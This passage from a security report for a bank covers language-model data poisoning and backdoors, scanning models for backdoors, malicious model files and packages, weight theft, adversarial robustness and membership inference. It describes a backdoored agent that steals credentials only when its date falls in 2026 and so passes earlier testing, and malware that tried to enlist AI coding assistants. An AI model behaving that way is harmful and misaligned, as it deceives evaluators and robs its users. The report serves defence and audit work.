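Calderbrook fine-tunes a language model rather than training one from scratch. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough for the attack to succeed on over 90% of prompts containing the trigger.

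*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 date and an extra action that sent credentials to the attacker. The agent then stole credentials only when its system date fell in 2026, so a buyer who tested it in December 2025 would have seen nothing wrong. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but when these outnumbered the clean ones, the agent also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes the attack easier to notice.

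The evidence for filtering poisoned examples out of training data is poor. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text in examples contributed by the public. Most configurations found none of the poison, which read like ordinary, relevant questions and answers. Calderbrook would do better to control who can add or relabel a document. It should also keep a few thousand carefully checked applications that only two or three people can change, and use them to compare each quarter's model with the previous one. That would catch a general decline in accuracy, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the checked applications.

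### Scanning a model for backdoors

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the data it was trained on, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme on this problem in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

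Trigger inversion was the more successful of the programme's two main methods. Neural Cleanse, an early example, searches for a pattern that pushes an image classifier towards each class it can output. It then flags any class whose pattern stands out from the rest, for instance because it is much smaller. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, found that Neural Cleanse detected anomalies in only about 18% of backdoored models that read handwritten digits. The search is also slow. In one TrojAI round on models that locate objects in pictures, existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University then found a way to narrow the search.

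Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has known clean and backdoored models for comparison. Reese and colleagues found that it was much less effective on large, complex models.

TrojAI reported accuracy mainly as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across 17 rounds, three teams using trigger inversion scored between 0.61 and 1.00. Purdue scored 0.90 to 0.92 on the first four image rounds, SRI International scored 0.71 on a model that monitors network traffic, and both scored 1.00 on language models.

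The report gives those perfect scores even though it also says that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Purdue's detector, BAIT, searches for the fixed sentence that an attacker has trained a model to produce after a trigger. The first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely even when the trigger is absent, so BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as an opening and checks whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to what follows. The method suits the models in that round, which had 7 billion parameters and backdoors that produced fixed sentences. TrojAI didn't test larger models or agents.

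Some detectors also struggled with weaker backdoors. The language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four detectors scored perfectly. When testers ran those four on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weak backdoors lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times may still find a weak backdoor good enough.

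Detectors often did well on the round their designers built them for and badly on others. They also raised false alarms over what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, shortcuts that a clean model has learned by accident, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. False alarms matter more in practice than in a contest where many of the models are backdoored. Suppose a company scans 1,000 public models, five of them backdoored, with a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will find four or five backdoored models and flag about 50 clean ones.

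Newer scanners look promising on small samples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. A sample of 13 clean models is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the parameters alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with well under a billion parameters. An attacker who knows this method can make it less effective.

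Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. One TrojAI method retrains the model on random labels until both its normal function and the backdoor are gone, then retrains it for its original task on a small clean set. The programme scored repairs by multiplying the share of attack success removed by the share of normal accuracy kept. A repair that cut attack success from 100% to 20% and kept 95% of accuracy would score 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. For a company like Calderbrook, which could start again from another public model, discarding the suspect model is usually cheaper than repairing it.

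### Files and packages that run code

Hiding an ordinary malicious program in a model file is much easier than making a backdoor in the parameters work. Many Python developers save models as pickle files, which store instructions for rebuilding an object. A program that loads a pickle file carries out those instructions, and an attacker can include one that opens a connection to their own computer. The safest option is a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Scanners for pickle files work by recognising suspicious instructions and can miss new ones. If a supplier offers only pickle files, the bank can convert them on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

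Packages carry the same risk, because installing one can run its author's code. In late August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. They had stolen a publishing token through a flaw in the project's automated workflow on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. On installation, the malicious versions searched the user's computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and tried to make AI coding assistants on the machine help. The code then posted what it found in new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts, where many victims first noticed something was wrong.

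The attackers behind the malicious Nx releases didn't tamper with any model, but a key stolen from a data scientist may give access to the store that holds the models and training data. The defences are the same as for other software. A company can pin the exact version and hash of every package, and stop packages from running scripts when they install. Waiting a few days before accepting new releases would have kept out the malicious Nx versions, which were available only for hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period.

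### Signatures, provenance and inventories

A digital signature lets a user check who released a file and whether it has changed since. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Software companies have done this for decades, and tools such as Sigstore, an open-source signing service, can sign model files too. Calderbrook should verify a signature when it downloads a model and sign its own classifier after training, so that its servers can refuse any model file it hasn't signed. A signature doesn't show that a model is harmless, because a supplier who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the backdoored model.

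A provenance record lists the data, code, base model and machine used to produce a model. The training system should write and sign the record, because staff may forget to do so and an intruder may falsify it. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the record identifies the models trained on it, although it can't prove that the data were clean.

An inventory gives the same information for the whole organisation. Software teams already keep lists of the components in each product, called software bills of materials. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. Calderbrook's entry for the classifier would name the base model, its hash and download date, each quarter's training data, and the person responsible. The entry for the e-mail agent would be shorter, because the bank rents that model and knows only what the supplier discloses. The contract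 should at least require the supplier to notify the bank when it changes the model.

### Theft of the weights

An intruder who copies a model's parameters, which developers often call its weights, has the whole model. A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by querying it. A thief who took Calderbrook's classifier could search for adversarial examples with no limit on attempts. The weights of a leading language model are worth far more, and governments may want them.

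Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting such weights. Each level describes the attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for an easy target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: operations to which those agencies give top priority.

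*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Many of the defences are familiar, such as keeping few copies, encrypting them and requiring two people to approve an export. Some laboratories apparently don't limit copies this way, since the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says their weights are still on researchers' laptops.

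Limits on outgoing data are particularly useful for large models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, and copying it out over a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. The same cap would delay the theft of a 200-megabyte image classifier by little more than three minutes, so Calderbrook has to rely on access controls.

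SL5 is still largely a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly resist such operations, appeared in 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the methods that make a model better. These are harder to protect than a file because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

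SL2 is a reasonable minimum for Calderbrook's classifier. SL3 is a reasonable minimum for its training images because they contain identity documents that criminals would buy and a dishonest employee could copy. The supplier is responsible for protecting the weights of the language model Calderbrook rents.

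## Making classifiers harder to fool

Even if Calderbrook has kept its training data clean and its model file safe, an applicant still chooses the photograph that the classifier receives, and ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist small changes to an image, includes an undefended network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of normal test pictures correctly, but none of them when an attacker can alter every pixel slightly.

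### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every attacker change in a stated set. Readers need to know that set to interpret a robust accuracy figure.

Researchers usually define the set of allowed changes by a maximum size, ε. Under the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit, no number in the picture may change by more than ε. The red, green and blue values of a pixel run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps, which a person barely notices. The ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

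Testers cannot try every allowed change to an input, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower the count. A mathematical proof gives a lower limit. For one small network on RobustBench, the two limits are close, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly.

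### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest error on the examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the smallest error after an attacker has done their worst to each example:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

E is the average over the data, δ is the change to the input x, and ‖δ‖ is its size. Training alternates between two nested problems. The inner one holds the model fixed and searches for the change that raises the loss most. The outer one adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the changed input.

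The usual inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random change and repeats this step:

new δ = clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ) )

The gradient shows, for each number in the picture, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. At each step, the attack uses only that direction and moves every number by the same amount, α. Clipping, the "projection" in projected gradient descent, then reduces any total change larger than ε to ε. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255.

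For example, the attack may so far have raised a pixel's green value by 7, from 120 to 127. If the gradient shows that more green would increase the loss, the next step adds 2. The total change would then be +9, which is over the limit, so clipping cuts it to +8 and the value becomes 128. If less green would increase the loss, the step subtracts 2, which reduces the change to +5 and the value to 125. One gradient calculation gives the direction of the step for every number in the picture.

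Ten-step training takes about nine times as much computation per round as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Developers can avoid most of the extra computation by taking a single step, but the resulting model may be less robust to larger changes. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one single-step method reached 22.68% robust accuracy on a task with 100 classes at the smallest change tested, close to the 23.78% for ten-step training. At the largest change, it scored 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for ten-step training.

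This kind of collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, doesn't show up in ordinary testing. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four training methods. Two of them had no robust accuracy once the limit reached 12/255, though one of those two still labelled 80% of clean pictures correctly.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training was one of many defences that researchers proposed after 2013, and most of the others failed. PGD and similar attacks need a useful gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless. For example, if a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before reading the picture, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But pictures that fool the classifier still exist,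 and an attacker can find them in other ways.

An attacker can get around a defence that uses rounding by keeping the rounding when computing the model's answer but ignoring it when computing the gradient. If the defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. An attacker with no gradient can still use random changes or a substitute model.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven depended on hidden gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Researchers who proposed later defences knew about this work and tried to test against attackers who adapt to the defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences,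 although the researchers behind nearly all of them had attempted such tests.

Partly in response, researchers began to use a standard set of attacks. AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, runs four attacks, including improved versions of PGD and one that uses no gradients. The choice of test makes a large difference. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the same training method scored 51.31% against a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% against AutoAttack. RobustBench's list includes two defences, published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, that score below 1%.

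Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. One 2020 defence on the leaderboard keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which makes the model's output change abruptly. The defence's robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but repeated random search that made some use of gradients reduced it to 7.40%.

A more recent case is MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on that suppresses small variations in the signals inside a trained network. Readers can compare three models with and without it using RobustBench and its table for the 100-class task.

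| Model that received the add-on | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest, 10 classes | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A 2023 model, 10 classes | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Another 2023 model, 100 classes | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The stronger attack works around the add-on's effect on the gradient. Under this attack, all three models are slightly less robust than they were before the addition, so the apparent gain probably came from making attacks harder to compute. Where the leaderboard's AutoAttack and best known attack columns differ, users should rely on the latter.

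### The best results so far

Researchers have tried hardest on CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of thing, such as horses and trucks. In 2018 the model that established PGD training had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy at 8/255. In April 2026 the leader was Bartoldson and colleagues' largest model, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Under attacks within that limit, the best model on the list therefore still misclassifies more than a quarter of the pictures.

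Models do worse on harder tasks. With 100 classes and the same limit, the best entry has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, researchers use half the limit, 4/255. The top model has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, but it uses MeanSparse, so the robust figure may be too high.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% and 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer. The RobustBench leaderboard doesn't list their model, so the figures rest on their own tests. Small differences between papers mean little in any case. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested on a quarter of the images to save computing time, and its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models.

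More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures each, then fitted a formula to the results. Training their best model, which used 300 million pictures, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Better training methods could change that forecast, since it extrapolates far beyond any model the team trained.

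People's accuracy on attacked pictures also seems to level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that about one in ten attacked pictures no longer looked like its original label. The study was small and the pictures were tiny, but it suggests that a limit of 8/255 doesn't always prevent an attack from changing what people see. A robust accuracy of 100% would then be the wrong target, because to reach it a model would have to label a picture "horse" even when people no longer see a horse.

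### The cost in accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, which hides how much clean accuracy they give up. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The size of the loss depends on the comparison. Robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 12.0 percentage points less than the best ordinary model of any design, but some of that gap comes from using an older design. Where Bunzel could find a figure for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the average losses were:

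| Task and limit | Models compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| 100 classes, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

The ordinary models' figures come from published papers and model collections, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The averages also include old models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 trail the best ordinary classifier, which has 99.5% accuracy, by 5.9 points.

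Developers have some control over the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The most common version of adversarial training has a setting, β, that determines how much weight attacked pictures get. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

Another option is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. One such pair on the leaderboard has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its method trains the classifier on generated images, as other methods do, and also on the image generator's internal representations of them.

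### Certificates from random noise

Adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust, because its inner search may miss the worst change to an input. Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness against any attack that changes the input by no more than a stated amount, including attacks not yet invented. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

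The method wraps an existing classifier f. To judge a picture, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs them all through f, and returns the class that wins the vote. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Suppose the true probability that f gives the winning class to a noisy copy is at least p, and p is more than one half. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the outcome of the vote, where:

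R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the distribution lies.

The proof starts from the fact that an attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share p of the original cloud, the worst for the defender is one that separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other such classifier keeps at least that share, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how f works.

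With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. A change of size 0.5 would leave the winning share at 61% or more, and one of size 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

In practice the system has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. It uses one small batch to guess the winning class and a separate, larger batch to find a lower bound on p at a chosen confidence level. Suppose all 1,000 copies in the larger batch agree, which would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is then the value for which p¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, or about 0.993, and R is about 1.23. With 100,000 copies in agreement, R rises only to about 1.91, so large certificates require a great many copies. If the lower bound is one half or less, the system issues no certificate.

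These sizes are small for a photograph. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers. Changing each of them by 8 steps would give an ℓ2 size of about 12, roughly ten times the radius in the second example.

Accuracy also falls, because f has to recognise noisy pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. Later methods have improved on these 2019 results, but adding more noise still lowers accuracy.

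### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that the answer stays the same for every picture close to this one, but not that the answer is right. If a forger prints a convincing identity card and photographs it, the classifier may label nearly every noisy copy of the photo genuine and give the photo a large certified radius. Neither smoothing nor adversarial training was designed to stop this attack, because it doesn't rely on small changes to a genuine picture.

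Cropping, rotating or blurring a photograph usually changes its pixels far more than the certificate covers, although the result looks much the same to a clerk. The certificate also applies only to the picture that reaches the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't protect against an attack on the step that resizes photographs. A backdoor could survive smoothing if the noise doesn't obscure its trigger.

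The system abstains when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also design a picture to make it abstain. Calderbrook can tolerate this because a clerk can look at the photograph, but an attacker could use it to overload the clerks.

### Choosing for the document checker

The two methods impose their costs in different places, and a check outside the model costs something else again.

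| | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | A check against official records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Average losses of 8 to 14 points at the usual ℓ∞ limits | 67% on ImageNet with light noise, 44% with heavy noise | The classifier is unaffected |
| Training | About nine times the cost per round, and often far more data | Close to ordinary training, with noise added | None |
| Delay per photograph | None for a network of the same size | 0.15 seconds for 100 copies; 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000 | Depends on the record holder |
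| Stops a good forgery | No | No | Often |

Calderbrook could accept the 0.15 seconds that Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, but at 100 copies their system abstained on 12% of normal pictures, which would mean a lot of extra work for clerks. With 1,000 copies, it abstained on 4%. The bank doesn't need a certificate for every applicant, so it could certify 1,000 test photographs once a quarter and give the results to its auditors. At the speed Cohen and colleagues measured, the certification would take about 31 hours.

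The computing time needed for training is harder to judge from the research, because most of it uses tiny pictures. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, their best model would have needed nearly two days on a large cluster of Google's AI chips to learn ten classes from pictures 32 pixels square. Calderbrook would be fine-tuning on 400,000 much larger photographs, though it wouldn't need a record score. It would do better to start from a public model that has already had adversarial training than to train a robust one from scratch.

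The bank can use Raff and colleagues' comparison of costs to decide whether the loss of accuracy is worth it, with one correction. Their formula assumes that a robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. On CIFAR-10 the best model gets 6% of clean pictures wrong and 26% of attacked ones. If r is the robust accuracy, p is now the share of inputs that are attacks, and cₙ and cₐ are again the costs of an ordinary error and a successful attack, the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy becomes:

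z = p r cₐ / (cₙ(1 − p))

If one application in 1,000 is an attack, costs are unchanged and r = 0.74, then z is 3.7 points instead of 4.5. A robust model that loses eight points would be worth using only if attacks made up more than about one in 460 applications.

Even that overstates the robust model's benefit, because p should count only the attacks that the model resists. Most of Calderbrook's attackers probably use forged cards and blurred photographs. If one attack in 20 is a computed change of a few steps per pixel, the acceptable loss falls below 0.2 of a point, and every method in Bunzel's comparison loses far more than that on average. A classifier with only two answers may lose less than one with ten or 1,000, so the bank should measure the loss on its own photographs before rejecting the robust model.

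On these figures, a second check outside the model does more for Calderbrook, provided it doesn't fail on the same documents. Another image classifier reading the same photograph is a poor choice because adversarial examples often work on several networks. A register of issued documents is better, because altering pixels doesn't add a false number to it. The chip in a modern passport is also better, because it holds data signed by the issuing government, and many phones can read it. If the classifier lets through 30% of forgeries and the register check lets through 5%, and the two fail independently, only 1.5% get past both. Neither check stops someone using a stolen genuine document, so the bank also has to compare the applicant's face with the picture on it.

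Meanwhile, the bank can improve the classifier against the attacks it actually sees by adding correctly labelled forgeries it has caught, along with correctly labelled blurred and cropped photographs, to the training data. This doesn't guarantee robustness, but it takes little extra work because clerks already collect the examples.

Full adversarial training becomes worthwhile in the two cases that Raff and colleagues treat as exceptions, which for Calderbrook would mean a stolen classifier file or a move to the phone app. It is also worthwhile if the random checks show that computed changes exceed the break-even rate, or if applicants come from countries whose registers the bank can't consult. In any of these cases, Calderbrook should keep the ordinary classifier running beside the robust one and send a clerk every photograph that the two classify differently. It should also run the attack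 tests on the whole system, including the step that resizes photographs, using attacks that account for that step's effect on the gradient.

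## Measuring what a model leaks through its answers

Calderbrook's classifier was trained on 400,000 identity documents, and its answers can reveal information about them. Training lowers a model's error on its training examples, so the finished classifier tends to be more confident about a photograph it was trained on than about a similar new one. Developers can't always avoid this. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a model may have to memorise some individual labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

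In membership inference, the attacker must already have the record and learns whether it was in the training data, which can reveal, for example, that a certain person applied to the bank. Training-data extraction recovers records the attacker may never have had. Model extraction saves the attacker the cost of developing a model and, like stealing the model file, allows an unlimited search for adversarial examples. Attackers generally can't recover the exact parameters through queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but a model that performs about as well is often enough.

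### Testing for one record

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the classifier reveals that one applicant's passport photograph was in its training data. The simplest test is whether the classifier's loss on the photograph is low. This test gives false positives on photographs that are easy to classify, such as a sharp picture of a common passport, because their loss is low even if the classifier wasn't trained on them.

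The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compares models trained with and without the record. The auditor trains many "shadow models" by the bank's own method, each on a random part of a large set of applications, so that some learn from the photograph and some don't. The auditor then measures every shadow model's loss on the photograph and fits one normal curve to the losses of each group. Finally, the auditor gets the real classifier's loss on the photograph and computes:

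Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

For example, the loss might average 1.0 in models trained with the photograph and 2.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the real classifier's loss is 0.75, Λ is about 20, so this loss is about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. The attack classifies the photograph as a member whenever Λ is above a chosen threshold.

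An outsider would find this much harder than the auditor does. Training good shadow models requires a large collection of similar identity documents, and the calculation requires scores that Calderbrook doesn't release.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Carlini and colleagues tried the simple loss test on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but it identified no members when they set the threshold to allow an FPR of only 0.1%. It was good at recognising pictures that were not in the training data, which is of little use to an attacker.

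"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" also compares two hypothetical attacks that try to tell whether a user's data was in the training set. One is always right about 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does real harm.

As with backdoor scanners, false alarms matter more when few of the cases tested are real. If an attack has a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, 98% of its positive results are correct when half of the people tested are members, but only about a third are correct when one person in 100 is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports such a fall in precision for models that developers have trained carefully to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of individual examples instead of general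 patterns). It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, because the few records it flags most confidently vary from one run to the next.

### Differential privacy

A developer can limit what every possible membership test achieves by training with differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M, which includes random steps, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible results:

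P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With an ε of 0.1, the probability can rise by about 11%, and with an ε of 1, it can rise by a factor of about 2.7. If one customer supplied three of the documents, the ε for that customer is roughly three times as large.

At each training step, the usual method shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size, so that no single record can move the parameters far. It then adds random noise to hide the record's remaining influence. The noise also makes the model less accurate, so developers often accept a large ε. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, as Vassilev and colleagues note. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the formula alone rules out very little. The real leak may be much smaller, because the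 guarantee covers the worst case.

### Auditing a claimed ε

An auditor can use the definition in reverse. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let A be all the trained models for which an attack answers "member". Then P(M(D) ∈ A) is the attack's TPR and P(M(D′) ∈ A) is its FPR, and rearranging the definition gives:

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

With a TPR of 5%, an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A supplier who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because an ε of 1 allows a TPR of at most 0.27% at that FPR.

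That calculation treats the two rates as exact, but an auditor must estimate them from a limited number of models. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack scores 50 true positives and one false positive. The formula gives an ε of 3.9, but it would have given an infinite ε if there had been no false positives. Auditors therefore use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR, calculated from the counts with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. At 95% confidence these are about 3.7% and 0.56%, which lowers the bound to 1.9. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound would be about 3.7. The auditor should also choose the attack's threshold on separate models, as *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) does, to avoid picking one that did well by chance.

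In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) ran such an audit on a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 for a model that reads handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled digit. Their attack, which guessed whether a model had been trained on the mislabelled digit, scored 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. From these counts they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a chance of error below one in ten billion. The cause was a programming mistake that had made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the number of examples in each training step. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

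Measuring leakage by training many models takes a lot of compute when the models are large. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) used about 980,000 trained models to get a bound at 99.9% confidence. Other methods need less compute because they plant many artificial records, known as canaries, in the data and train only one model.

A measured ε above the claimed value refutes the claim, but a low one doesn't confirm it, because a stronger attack, or the same attack on a more unusual record, might have succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 digits before choosing the one that leaked most, and point out that a failed attack on that digit would have proved nothing about the others. Buyers should also check which end of the confidence interval a tool reports. One mode of *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a privacy audit framework, reports the upper end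 at the most revealing threshold. This suits a developer who doesn't want to underestimate a leak, but it can't show that a supplier's claim is false.

Inspecting the code can be more productive than attacking the finished model. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran differential privacy programs on two datasets that differed in one record, using identical random numbers, and compared the programs' internal values. They found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. Unlike an attack, which shows only that a mistake exists, this approach also locates it.

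### The dispute over language models

Training shadow models for a large language model takes so much compute that most researchers have used less demanding tests. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to about 1 billion parameters on web text, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. On models trained for one pass over the usual amount of text for their size, LiRA's highest AUC (the measure that TrojAI used for backdoor detectors) was 0.699, where guessing would score 0.5. That result was for a model with 85 million parameters. Against the largest model, the AUC was 0.553.

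Repeating training data made the attack more successful. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 but didn't improve its true-positive rate at the lowest false-positive rates.

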